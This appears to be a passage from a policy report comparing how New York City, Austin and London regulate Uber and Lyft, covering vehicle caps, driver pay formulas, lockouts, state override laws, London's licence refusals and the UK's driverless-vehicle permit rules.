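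Drivers had also changed the politics. The suicides made the cap a question about livelihoods as well as waiting times. Uber could no longer easily claim to speak for its drivers, because the Taxi Workers Alliance had recruited many of them and another group, the Independent Drivers Guild, had formed in 2016. The council also had a 2018 study which found that 85% of drivers earned less than the minimum wage (News 12, 2024). It is hard to say which of these mattered most. The yellow-cab debts, which lenders had mostly caused, probably helped the law pass, although it did nothing to reduce them.

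The cap remains in place, and the taxi commission reviews it every year. Its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* reported 103,618 for-hire vehicles in good standing, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Of the 1,241 new licences issued in the past year, 97% were for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Average waits have stayed between 4.5 and 6.6 minutes since 2018, so passengers have not faced the 25-minute waits that Uber's app showed in 2015. The average was 5.4 minutes in January 2026, although Uber and Lyft had provided almost 5% more trips in December than a year earlier.

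One reason may be that Uber now passes some requests to yellow taxis. In one recent month it forwarded more than 800,000 in Manhattan alone, which frees its own drivers to work in the other boroughs. The commission knows this because since mid-2025 it has required taxi-booking apps to report where each request came from. The cap's effect on congestion is much less clear. Traffic entering central Manhattan fell by 11% between January and October 2025, but that was the first year of the city's congestion toll.

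The cap also imposes a cost on drivers like the one they faced under the old medallion system. Someone who wants to drive for Uber but cannot get a licence for a car has to rent a car that already has one. The commission estimated in 2025 that a driver's costs were $1.028 a mile in a rented petrol car and $0.753 in an owned one. Part of that difference pays for the convenience of renting, but the commission acknowledges that limiting licences has expanded the rental market. Existing drivers have defended the limit. In 2023 the city planned to issue unlimited licences for electric cars, and the Taxi Workers Alliance sued within days. A judge temporarily stopped the plan, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Judge Blocks City From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber/Lyft Licenses* (2023).

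### The pay formula

A second 2018 statute, Local Law 150, required the taxi commission to set a minimum payment for each ride-hailing trip that took drivers' expenses into account. The rule took effect in February 2019. It was meant to give drivers at least $27.86 an hour before expenses and $17.22 after them, according to the UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023), which the Taxi Workers Alliance commissioned.

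The per-mile rate covers the cost of running the car, and the per-minute rate pays for the driver's time. Both would leave drivers short if they covered only the time with a passenger, because drivers also wait for requests and travel to pickups. The formula therefore divides each rate by a utilisation rate, the share of drivers' working time or distance that they spend carrying passengers:

minimum pay = miles × (per-mile rate ÷ distance utilisation) + minutes × (per-minute rate ÷ time utilisation)

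If drivers are logged in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million of them, time utilisation is 50%. A trip that would pay $20 based on the trip alone then pays $40, and the extra $20 covers the time drivers spend logged in without a passenger.

Until 2025, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission divided both its per-mile and per-minute rates by 58%. Its *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) replaced that figure with 53.3% for time and 68.5% for distance. The two differ because drivers can wait a long time without driving many miles. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the per-mile rate of $0.850 divided by 0.685 gives $1.241, or $9.31 for the distance. The per-minute rate of about 35 cents divided by 0.533 gives $0.659, or $19.77 for the time. The commission puts the total at $29.07, a cent less than the sum of these amounts because of rounding, compared with about $23 under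 the original 2019 rates.

The commission described the change as a 5% raise, but it was measuring from its 2024 rates, and inflation adjustments had already raised pay in March 2025. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* and its *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026) give the figures needed to compare the same trip at each step:

| Rates from | Per mile | Per minute | 7.5 miles in 30 minutes |
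|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1.414 | $0.605 | $28.76 |
| August 2025 | $1.241 | $0.659 | $29.07 |
| March 2026 | $1.283 | $0.681 | $30.05 |

On the day the rule changed, the example trip, which averages 15 miles per hour, paid about 1% more. Trips averaging more than about 19 miles per hour paid less than before, because the per-mile rate fell by 17.3 cents and the per-minute rate rose by 5.4 cents. In comments published with the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), drivers complained that the per-mile rate had dropped by 12%, and a night driver said that he was earning less.

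The estimate of expenses was just as contentious. The commission's economist, James Parrott, surveyed more than 89,000 drivers, but after he removed outliers the response rate was only 4.8%. His fuel and insurance figures were close to those in a study Uber paid for, but he put the cost of buying a car at 28 cents a mile, while Uber's consultants put it at about 14. After the companies objected that he had given old cars almost no resale value, the commission lowered its per-mile figure from $0.871 to $0.850.

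### Pay, waiting times and lockouts

In the early evidence that Hall reviews, average driver earnings rose by about 9% in 2019, or $340 million in all, while waits became shorter and trips kept growing. But the evidence compares New York with itself over time, without a similar city that had no pay rule, and the cap on vehicles had begun only six months before the pay floor. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much each policy contributed.

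The cap on cars and the pay floor probably depended on each other. Hall explains that higher pay normally attracts more drivers, who then spend more time waiting, until hourly earnings fall back to roughly where they started. A pay floor therefore raises earnings for long only if something limits the number of drivers. After the floor took effect, Uber and Lyft stopped accepting new drivers and restricted how many could log in at quiet times. The gains went to drivers who were already on the apps and could stay on them.

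The commission told the council that full-time app drivers' median gross earnings had reached $63,000, up from $50,000 in 2019 (citymeetings.nyc, *TLC industry overview and trip statistics*, 2025). Prices rose by roughly a fifth over those years, so most of the increase only kept pace with inflation. Uber and Lyft drivers now earn between $43,000 and $54,000 a year before tax, and yellow-cab drivers between $40,000 and $58,000, according to the November 2026 city report that Khalifeh covered. App drivers' minimum rates rise with inflation each year, but yellow-cab fares have risen once in 14 years, and cab drivers' operating costs have grown by about 16% since 2022.

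The pay rule was meant to get companies to keep drivers busy by hiring fewer of them. Uber and Lyft did stop recruiting in 2019, but the commission complained in 2025 that over the years they had taken on more drivers than they had trips for. In 2019 and again in 2024, they also locked existing drivers out of the apps to raise utilisation, since a driver who cannot log in does not count as waiting. The old rule gave them an incentive to do this. Each January the commission measured the industry's actual utilisation for the previous year. If it was at least 53%, the commission kept dividing by 58% when it calculated pay. If it was lower, the commission divided by the actual figure, which would have raised pay by at least 9% at once. In the last 12 months without lockouts, utilisation was only 53.3%.

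Uber began the second round of lockouts in May 2024 and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. The NYC Comptroller warned that lockouts could cost drivers more than $1 billion a year in pay, but that looks too high. Around 80,000 drivers with median gross earnings of $1,100 to $1,400 a week make roughly $5 billion a year. Lockouts could reduce that by a fifth through the pay formula only if utilisation without them was below 50%.

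Since 2025, companies have had to give drivers 72 hours' notice before blocking their access to the app on a given day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must keep the app open for 16 hours, unless the driver has broken a rule or reached the city's limits on driving time. Each violation carries a $500 fine. The commission also stopped adjusting the utilisation rates automatically, so lockouts no longer automatically hold pay down. But if drivers start waiting longer between trips, their pay will not rise until the commission writes a new rule.

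The commission can police this using the records it collects. At least every 60 seconds, companies must report each available car's position and the distance it has covered since the last report. When a car becomes unavailable, they must give a reason from a list that includes "supply management". Bhairavi Desai, who leads the Taxi Workers Alliance, said in Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* that the companies had also used the threat of lockouts to turn drivers against the pay rules. Uber did something similar with passengers in 2015, but this time the city could check the companies' account against the data they had reported.

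### Limits on the city's power

Lyft sued over the original pay formula and lost, and an appeals court upheld the rule in 2020. Uber had more success challenging an increase that the commission adopted in November 2022. Its lawsuit forced the commission to explain its method more fully, and the commission put a revised increase into effect in March 2023 (NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2023). The lawsuits delayed the city but did not remove its authority over driver pay.

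A 2026 law that would have stopped companies from removing drivers from their apps without advance notice has fared worse. In July, a week before it was due to take effect, the federal judge Gregory Woods blocked it while the companies' lawsuits continue, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice* (2026). He found that the law protected too narrow a group of drivers to justify such a severe interference with the companies' contracts, which the US Constitution protects. Unions have asked the Second Circuit to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. A favourable state statute did not help the city because the objection came from federal law.

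The state also still controls some of the money. Every yellow-cab ride carries a 50-cent surcharge for the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, the state agency that runs the subway. In October 2026, after four cab drivers died on the job over the summer, the Taxi Workers Alliance, Uber and Marblegate jointly asked for that money, about $24 million a year, to pay for a drivers' health fund. The city cannot grant this without the state legislature. The city does choose who runs the taxi commission, and in November Mayor Zohran Mamdani nominated three worker advocates to its board (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Nominates Three Worker Advocates to Fight for Taxi Drivers*, 2026). Desai said that without a full board the commission could not use its authority over the companies.

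## Austin: the fingerprint vote and the wave of state override laws

New York City kept its ride-hailing rules because the state legislature did not override them. Austin's council also passed strict rules, and voters upheld them against the most expensive campaign in the city's history, but the Texas legislature overrode them a year later.

### The ordinance and the referendum

Uber and Lyft began carrying passengers in Austin in mid-2014, although city officials said they needed permits and had none. A year earlier their rival SideCar had agreed to switch off its app until the council updated its rules. In September 2014 the council voted 6–1 to let the companies operate temporarily. It passed permanent rules 9–2 in December 2015, according to *Disrupting Democracy* (Claypool, 2016), a highly critical account of Uber written for the consumer group Public Citizen.

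The most disputed rule required drivers to pass a fingerprint-based criminal record check, as taxi drivers already did. Austin also limited surge pricing and capped drivers' time on the app at 12 hours in any 24, according to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report by two labour advocacy groups.

In the weeks before the council vote, Uber reused the tactic that had worked in New York and added a horse-and-buggy option to its app. It called the option "Kitchen's Uber" after Ann Kitchen, the council member who had written most of the proposal. After the rules passed, a political committee funded largely by Uber and Lyft paid people to collect the more than 25,000 signatures needed to make the council either drop the fingerprint rule or hold a referendum. The council chose the referendum.

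Proposition 1 would have let the companies keep using their own background checks instead of fingerprinting drivers, but the campaign's leaflets and social media posts made a yes vote sound like a vote for stricter checks. Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million, while the previous record for an Austin campaign was $1.2 million, in a race for mayor. MIT Technology Review's *Hailing a Different Ride in Austin* (2017) puts the companies' spending at $8.2 million. They outspent one opposing committee 50 to 1.

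On 7 May 2016 the proposition lost by 56% to 44%. The companies had spent about $200 for each vote they won, and two days later they stopped service in the city.

Uber and Lyft could probably have stayed in Austin. Houston also required fingerprints, and Uber kept operating there while it pressed the city for concessions, although Lyft left. New York's taxi commission fingerprints drivers too. Leaving Austin was a way to punish the city for its rule, and the companies lost fairly little by doing it. Claypool points out that a taxi business cannot easily abandon its medallions and cars, while Uber owned no vehicles and gave up only future growth in one city.

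### Fingerprints and name checks

A fingerprint check compares a person's prints with criminal records held by the state and the FBI, so a false name does not defeat it. A commercial name check searches databases of court and other public records, using details such as name and date of birth. It can miss someone who has used an alias or confuse two people with the same name. But some state and FBI records list an arrest without showing whether a conviction followed, so a fingerprint check can count against someone whose charges were dropped.

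There seems to be no good evidence comparing how often drivers screened with and without fingerprints went on to harm passengers. The indirect evidence is mixed. In 2017 Massachusetts ran its own checks on nearly 71,000 drivers whom the companies had already accepted, and it rejected about 8,200 of them. That suggests the companies' screening was too lax, but Massachusetts did not use fingerprints. It had access to state records and looked further into the past. Maryland's Public Service Commission decided in December 2016 that Uber and Lyft could keep their own checks if they strengthened them.

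Fingerprints are probably better at establishing who an applicant is, but the rules on which convictions disqualify a driver, and for how long, may matter more. Under the state law that replaced Austin's ordinance, a conviction for violence or theft bars a driver for only seven years. A fingerprint match to an eight-year-old assault conviction would not by itself keep an applicant off the app, unless the applicant was on the national sex offender register.

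The effect on safety also depends on what passengers do if the companies leave. Someone who would have taken an Uber home from a bar might drive instead, and background checks don't measure that risk.

### A year without Uber and Lyft

About 10,000 drivers lost their work, according to *After Winning Regulatory Battle Against Ride-Sharing Firms, Austin Turns to Black Market and Deregulation*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Some of them began arranging rides through Facebook groups, where nobody checked drivers. One group soon had about 6,500 members.

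New apps launched within a month. The most popular was RideAustin, a nonprofit started with $7 million from the local technology industry, followed by Fasten and Fare, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024). RideAustin took the lead partly by cutting its rates to 99 cents a mile. In all, 12 app-based services entered the market, though many did not last.

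Researchers treated the shutdown as a natural experiment. Between 1 November and 31 December 2016, they ran an online survey of people who had used Uber or Lyft in Austin. Of the 1,840 respondents, 1,214 described their last trip before the shutdown, and the researchers asked how they now made the same kind of trip (Di, Fabusuyi and colleagues, 2019, *Inferred Switching Behavior in Response to Re-entry of Uber and Lyft*).

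The University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017) reports that 42% of survey respondents switched to another ride-hailing app and 41% to their own cars. Only 3% switched to public transport, and 9% bought a car because of the shutdown. Respondents made the trip an average of 5.65 times a month before the shutdown and 2.01 times afterwards, a fall of 64%. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Measuring the Impact of Disruption of Uber/Lyft in Austin, Texas*, a summary of the same survey, gives the share who switched to their own cars as 45%.

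The public transport figure matters to city planners. Borkholder and colleagues cite a San Francisco survey in which a third of ride-hailing passengers said they would otherwise have taken public transport. Respondents to the Austin survey reported what they had done, which is usually better evidence than what people say they would do. But Austin depends much more on cars than San Francisco does, so both results may be right.

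The survey has serious limits. Respondents had to remember trips from six months earlier, and an online survey of former customers probably attracts people who missed the service. Robert Hampshire, the lead author, said the results did not generalise to all of Austin or to other cities. The survey also had no comparison city, so some of the fall in trips may have had other causes.

The replacement apps did better than Uber and Lyft's supporters might have expected. Di and colleagues examined 184 respondents who had moved to another app, and 94 of them thought Uber and Lyft were no better overall. We can't tell from this whether RideAustin could have survived against them for long, because its users answered before they had the chance to switch back.

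### House Bill 100

In 2015, Uber had tried and failed to get the Texas legislature to override city rules. The day after the Austin vote, state senator Charles Schwertner promised another attempt. Two Senate bills died in committee in March 2017, but House Bill 100 passed with 62 Republican and 12 Democratic sponsors. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May 2017. It took effect immediately, and Uber and Lyft resumed service in Austin the same day.

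The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* (2017) makes the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state". Cities may not tax the companies, license them, set their fares or impose any other requirement. The law also voided every existing local ordinance on the subject. Airports and cruise terminals may still charge reasonable fees and set some rules, and cities may apply traffic laws to ride-hailing drivers if they apply them to everyone else.

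The state took up only some of the powers that cities lost. Its licensing department must give a permit to any company that meets the requirements and pays the fee, so no government in Texas can cap the number of cars. No government there limits surge pricing or drivers' hours either. Only the state can shut a company down, by suspending or revoking its permit for breaking the law.

Companies run their own background checks, using a commercial database and the national sex offender website, and must repeat them every year. They have to keep records of individual rides for five years, but a city can obtain trip data only if a company agrees to share it. Public bodies that receive company records cannot release them without a court order or subpoena. San Francisco, by contrast, had a state agency that collected detailed reports and could later decide to publish them.

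House Bill 100 also made drivers independent contractors "for all purposes" if they agree to it in writing and the company does not control their hours, territory or other work. Borkholder and colleagues could not find any public hearing on the bill at which legislators or the companies raised drivers' employment status.

Supporters of the Texas override law included Uber, Lyft, AT&T and the state's main business association. Texas Action, a free-market group, objected because it wanted the legislature to remove local rules without replacing them with state rules. It also opposed letting airports charge fees. Texas later passed a robotaxi law that similarly kept cities from regulating the service.

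### How many states overrode their cities

Texas acted fairly late. Rosebrook (2019), in *Uber Politics*, a doctoral dissertation based on an original dataset of state laws from 2009 to 2018, counts 26 states with ride-hailing laws by the end of 2015 and another 14 by the end of 2016. Gali Racabi, who teaches at Cornell's school of industrial and labour relations, compiled a second dataset. These and two other counts give different totals:

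| Source | Period covered | States with a ride-hailing law | States that override cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M Transportation Institute | to May 2017 | 45 | 37 |
| Borkholder and colleagues | to January 2018 | 48 | 41 |
| Racabi | to 2018 | 49 | 42 |
| Rosebrook | to end of 2018 | 49 | 38, plus 4 through utility commissions |

The counts differ partly because of timing. Texas changed its law a few weeks after the first count, and Vermont passed the 49th state law in 2018. The rest of the difference comes from what was counted. Some early laws, like Texas's, dealt only with insurance, but Racabi finds that 45 of the 49 states went beyond it. Rosebrook separates states that expressly forbid local rules from four, including California, that leave regulation of the companies to a state utility commission. Together the two groups total 42, the same as Racabi's total.

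The totals also group together states with different laws. New York counts as overriding cities, although its law exempts New York City. Illinois, by contrast, set only minimum standards. For most purposes, the most precise claim the evidence supports is that about 40 states restrict local regulation.

Most of the laws are similar because they share a source. In 2014 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that gives state legislators model bills, circulated a draft ride-hailing law. The draft defined the companies as technology businesses rather than taxi firms and exempted them from the rules for common carriers (businesses that transport the public for pay). It set insurance minimums that depended on what the driver was doing, including $1 million while a passenger was in the car. It also made the companies responsible for checking their own drivers and vehicles.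 Rosebrook found very similar insurance terms in all 49 states and a common-carrier exemption in 42.

The ALEC draft did not expressly forbid local rules and barely addressed whether drivers were employees. States added provisions on both. Racabi counts 32 states whose laws address drivers' employment status, usually in a way that supports treating them as contractors. Fewer laws protect the public. Borkholder and colleagues report that about a dozen protect passengers' privacy and a handful limit surge pricing or drivers' hours.

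### The lobbying record

Uber had 370 registered lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, according to Borkholder and colleagues. In Texas, it used 26 lobbyists in 2017. Texas lobbyists report their pay in ranges, and for Uber and Lyft together those ranges add up to between $2.7 million and $5.2 million for the 2015 legislative session, 2016 and the first half of 2017. This successful state lobbying cost the companies less than the city referendum they had lost.

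The lobbyists also helped write the laws. Borkholder and colleagues read emails between companies and officials in six states and found that Uber wrote or co-wrote the first drafts in Oregon and Ohio. In Florida, a senator's staff sent Uber a draft and called it "our Uber language". The emails are direct evidence of influence, though the researchers chose the six states partly because the companies had been so active there.

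Rosebrook tested whether lobbying explained why some states passed laws sooner than others. Her model covers 49 states in each year from 2014 to 2018 and shows no clear effect of lobbying, party control or action by the state's largest city. Union membership was the only clear predictor. Each extra percentage point of unionised workers lowered the odds that a state would pass a law in a given year by about a sixth. That result weakened when she used a second method, which models how long each state took to act.

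Rosebrook found no effect from lobbying, but that result is not very informative. She recorded only whether Uber or Lyft had a registered lobbyist in a state that year, so one lobbyist counted the same as 26. Nearly every state also passed a law within four years, which left little variation to explain. Her results count more strongly against the idea that the laws were simply a Republican attack on Democratic cities. Colorado passed the first of these laws under a Democratic governor who supported it.

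### One rule or many

Supporters of state control in Texas mainly argued that rules should be uniform. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017), which sets out the sponsors' case for House Bill 100, blamed "an inefficient and confusing patchwork" of local rules for keeping companies out of some areas. Without uniform rules, a driver living between Austin and San Antonio might need two permits and two background checks to work in both cities. That could be enough to make a part-time driver give up one of them. *R Street applauds Texas passage of H.B. 100* (2017), a statement from the R Street Institute, a think tank, also blamed local rules for driving Uber and Lyft out of some of the state's largest cities.

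Opponents reply that the companies could easily handle local differences, since their software already changed prices by district every few minutes. This argument is persuasive for fares and reporting but less so for fingerprinting, which requires each driver to appear in person. Twenty Texas cities had their own ordinances by 2017, and the companies still operated in many of them.

But uniformity does not require weak rules. Texas could have required fingerprints everywhere, or made cities accept each other's driver permits. House Bill 100 combined a single statewide rule with the lighter screening that Austin's voters had rejected, and the argument against a patchwork of city rules supports only the statewide rule.

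Chicago kept planning powers that cities elsewhere lost. Because Illinois set minimum rules that cities could add to, Chicago could require trip records, and it learned that ride-hailing companies had provided 102.5 million trips there in 2018. The mayor then proposed a $3 fee on solo trips downtown, where traffic was worst. Austin could not have charged that fee and could have obtained the records only with the companies' consent.

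### Proposition 22: override by ballot

California's cities lost control of ride-hailing companies in 2013, but it remained unclear who could regulate drivers' pay. In September 2019 the state passed Assembly Bill 5, which made it harder for companies to classify workers as contractors. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, and spent about $200 million on the campaign. Voters approved the measure on 3 November 2020.

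The measure makes app-based drivers independent contractors as long as companies do not set their hours, require them to accept particular jobs or stop them from working for rivals. In return, drivers get minimum earnings, health care subsidies and some insurance. According to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*, the state also "occupies the field" in four areas, so cities may not make their own rules on drivers' pay, their schedules and benefits, their licensing and insurance, or their rights when a company drops them.

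San Francisco therefore cannot copy New York's pay floor, which covers waiting time. Proposition 22 guarantees earnings only from when a driver accepts a request until the trip ends. A spokesman for the measure argued that 58 counties and more than 480 cities could not each set their own requirements. The Partnership for Working Families, which helped produce *Uber State Interference*, replied that the measure's purpose was to block local policy.

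A ballot measure can bind the state legislature as well as cities. Proposition 22 allowed legislators to amend it only by a seven-eighths vote, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. In August 2021 a county judge, Frank Roesch, struck down the whole measure, partly because it limited the legislature's power over workers' compensation. A state appeals court reversed most of his decision in March 2023 but removed a clause that treated some later laws, including laws on collective bargaining, as amendments. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024. In 2025 the legislature gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise, so drivers in San Francisco can bargain over pay, though the city still cannot set it.

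## London: a city that could refuse a licence

Uber chose to leave Austin. In London the regulator, Transport for London (TfL), twice refused the company a licence, and both times Uber kept operating while it appealed. TfL also runs the Underground and the buses, and the mayor chairs its board. Parliament gave TfL its power over Uber and could take it away.

### The fit-and-proper test

British law separates taxis, which may pick up passengers in the street, from private hire vehicles, or minicabs, which may carry only passengers who have booked. Uber is a private hire operator. Under the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998, TfL licenses the driver, the car and the company that takes the booking. All three licences must come from the same authority, a requirement that UKTN's *Wayve and Uber move closer to autonomous rides in London* (2026) calls the "triple-lock".

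TfL must also be satisfied that the operator is "fit and proper" to hold a licence. The statute does not define the phrase, so officials can consider a company's conduct as a whole, including how honestly it deals with them. Texas, by contrast, must give a permit to any ride-hailing company that meets a fixed list of requirements. A London operator that loses its licence can appeal to a magistrates' court and keep operating until the court decides.

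### Greyball and the first refusal

Uber obtained a five-year licence in May 2012, according to a chronology by Hogan Lovells, the law firm that represented it. On 22 September 2017 Transport for London (TfL) refused to renew the licence. About 3.5 million people and 40,000 drivers used the app in London, TechCentral reported. TfL objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, obtained drivers' medical certificates and criminal record checks, and explained its use of a program called Greyball (Post & Parcel's *TfL not renewing Uber licence for London*).

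Greyball identified people whom Uber did not want to serve and showed them a false version of the app. In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used it against officials in Portland, Oregon, and elsewhere who were ordering rides to catch illegal drivers. The officials saw cars that did not exist, or none at all. Within days Uber said it would stop using Greyball against regulators. TfL's complaint was about how Uber had explained the software, which was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. Uber maintained that it had never used Greyball to evade inspectors in Britain. But any regulator that tests taxi services or AI agents by posing as a customer has reason to worry about software that can recognise inspectors.

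Uber asked its customers to sign an online petition against the decision. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied that TfL had decided independently as the legal regulator (Mayor of London's *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017)). In New York, Uber's passengers had helped to defeat a mayor's proposal in a week. Passengers had less influence in London because TfL was applying a statutory test and would have to defend its reasons in court.

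By the time of the appeal, Uber had introduced 24-hour telephone support, a better process for reporting crimes, limits on drivers' hours and improved insurance, according to ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London*. It had also restricted drivers' use of the app outside their own area. TfL no longer opposed a licence, though it still tested Uber's evidence. Uber asked for 15 months instead of the usual five years, and on 26 June 2018 the chief magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, agreed, with conditions (TaxiPoint's *Uber win London operators licence appeal* (2018)). Khan said Uber had accepted that the original refusal was justified. Local Government Lawyer's *London cabbies fail in High Court challenge* reported that the High Court rejected a challenge to the ruling by a group of black-cab drivers, who alleged bias because of the financial links of the judge's husband.

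The court considered whether Uber was fit to hold a licence by the time of the hearing, as well as whether TfL had been right to refuse one the previous September. A refusal therefore gave Uber until the hearing to reform, and a strong reason to do so.

### The second refusal and the later renewals

When the 15 months ended, TfL gave Uber only two more months and set 20 conditions. On 25 November 2019 it again refused Uber a licence. A change to Uber's systems had let people upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts. A passenger who checked the picture in the app would see that it matched the driver, although the account and licence belonged to someone else. This happened on at least 14,000 trips, all uninsured. The fraud defeated a safeguard that California also relies on, the driver's picture.

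TfL acknowledged that Uber had improved, but in its statement, *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*, it said it would look particularly at whether managers had "robust controls" over changes to the app. This is unusually close to the problem of supervising AI agents. Uber had passed a court's test in 2018, but a later software change helped cause the failure that led TfL to refuse its next licence.

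Before the second appeal, Uber introduced a check that compares a new photograph of the driver with the one on file, and it tightened its review of drivers' documents. In September 2020, after a three-day hearing, the deputy chief magistrate, Tan Ikram, found the company fit and proper and granted it an 18-month licence. TfL itself renewed the licence for 30 months in March 2022, and Uber still held a licence in August 2026.

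Uber never had to stop service in London during these disputes, so TfL's power to shut it down was weaker in practice than it looked. But the company had to change its procedures twice, and for years it held only short licences, so it had to keep proving itself to renew them. It is hard to say how many crimes or crashes the new procedures prevented.

### The European ruling

On 20 December 2017 the European Court of Justice, whose rulings then bound Britain, ruled on whether Uber was a transport business. A Barcelona taxi association had sued Uber's Spanish subsidiary over UberPop, a service that used unlicensed drivers in their own cars. Uber argued that it supplied an "information society service", the European Union's term for a service sold electronically at a distance.

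The label mattered because EU law protects such services. Member states generally may not require an online business to get permission before it starts, and they may restrict one based in another member state only on limited grounds. Uber ran its European app from the Netherlands. If Uber had won, Spanish authorities would have found it much harder to require a licence.

The court accepted that connecting passengers with drivers could, in principle, be a separate information service. But it found that Uber had created a supply of rides by amateur drivers who would not otherwise have found passengers, and had "decisive influence" over the terms. Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected it, and had some control over the cars and the drivers' conduct. The court therefore concluded that the app was part of a larger service whose main component was transport.

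EU treaties treat transport separately from other services, and the EU had no common rules for rides of this kind. Each country could therefore regulate them or let its cities do so. This preserved the national differences in Uber's reception, which the political scientist Kathleen Thelen has compared. In London the ruling had little immediate effect because Uber already held an operator's licence, but it ruled out one argument that Uber didn't need one.

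California's regulator had relied heavily on the fact that Uber collected the fare. The European test depends more broadly on who controls the service, and it does not cover every app. In 2019 the same court held that Airbnb was an information service, partly because hosts set their own prices. In 2020 it ruled the same way on a Romanian app that passed bookings to licensed taxi drivers without setting fares. A robotaxi company could hardly use this defence, because it has no independent drivers to connect with passengers. A company whose AI agent did licensed work itself would have much the same difficulty.

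### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives TfL a smaller role in regulating driverless cars. It separates approval of the technology from permission to sell rides.

Under Part 1, which covers the technology, a national authority will decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. This part is not yet in force, and the government plans to complete it in the second half of 2027. Until then, the Vehicle Certification Agency, a national body, assesses vehicles under a 2018 law.

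The new system will also divide responsibility for a car with nobody in the driving seat. An "authorised self-driving entity", probably the developer or manufacturer, will be responsible for how the car drives. A "no-user-in-charge operator" will deal with problems during the journey. A permit holder will be responsible for the passenger service, including accessibility and safeguarding. One company may fill all three roles. This partly addresses Reed and colleagues' worry that a firm using an agent may not understand or control it, because the developer stays responsible for the driving when another company sells the rides.

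Part 5, which covers passenger services, came into force in May 2026. Section 82 lets the national government grant a permit, which must specify the area, the vehicles or types of vehicle, the period and any conditions. Section 83 exempts permitted services from taxi, private hire and bus law. A driverless car under a permit is not a private hire vehicle "for any purpose", so the fit-and-proper test that TfL used against Uber does not apply to it.

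Section 85 gives the local licensing authority a veto in return. If the service would have needed a taxi or private hire licence with a human driver, the government may not grant the permit without the consent of every licensing authority in the area. Each authority has six weeks to reply, and the law treats silence, or a refusal without written reasons, as consent. This prevents a council from blocking a service by delay, but it also means that a council that objects must give its reasons in time.

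The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes consent as a yes or no answer to the application as submitted. An authority that wants a smaller fleet or different pick-up points has to negotiate before the formal request arrives. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), another national body, handles applications and enforcement. The result for London is quite different from private hire:

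| Power | Private hire with a driver | Driverless service with a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | TfL licenses operator, driver and car | DVSA grants the permit, but TfL can veto it |
| Conditions | TfL sets them | DVSA sets them; TfL can bargain beforehand |
| Data | TfL can inspect booking records | DVSA can require companies to share data with TfL |
| Shutdown | TfL can suspend, revoke or refuse to renew | DVSA decides; TfL can comment |

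Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". But the guidance requires fresh consent when an operator asks to add vehicles, so Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, slightly overstates the point by calling TfL's consent one-off. If TfL agreed to a permit for 50 named cars, the company would have to return before running 500. However, section 82 allows a permit to describe a type of vehicle without listing each one, so TfL would be wise to agree only to applications that state a number.

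The permit scheme is weaker on data. Under section 88, an authority commits an offence if it passes on information it received under a permit condition, or uses it for another purpose, unless regulations or another law allow it. The company can also agree to the wider use. If TfL received trip records to monitor safety, it might need one of these permissions before using them to plan bus routes. San Francisco's planners had trouble getting such records at all.

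### London's pilots in 2026

In June 2025 the government brought forward small driverless pilots, which it hoped to see by spring 2026. The first commercial service started on 3 September and did not use the new permits. Instead, TfL licensed Wayve's cars as private hire vehicles, which passengers book through Uber. Wayve, a British company, supplies the driving software, but a licensed driver sits behind the wheel and remains legally responsible (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. The service started with 12, on an app with 45,000 other drivers (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*).

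London therefore has more control over this trial than it would have over a fully driverless one. TfL licenses the operator, the driver and the car, and can use any of the three licences to stop the trial.

By mid-October nobody had formally applied for a driverless permit in London. Waymo, Google's sister company, was testing cars in the city, and Lyft's ride-hailing app Freenow was testing in Brent with the Chinese company Baidu. Those two expect to offer public rides in 2027 but have not said whether a safety driver will be on board. Anonymous sources blamed the delay on TfL, which had not published guidelines on when it would consent. The missing guidelines can't be the whole explanation, because the law gives TfL only six weeks to answer a formal request, with or without them. But a refusal ends the application and the Act provides no specific appeal, so companies have good reason to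 wait until they know what TfL wants. Kersley also found that infighting at TfL and technical limits contributed to the delay.

In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommended moving the permit power to TfL. The committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets and noted that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs. In a YouGov poll for the committee, 42% of Londoners opposed robotaxis and 29% supported them. Khan is also lobbying for more power and has raised the possibility of capping the number of robotaxis, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report.

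### Approving the technology and the service separately

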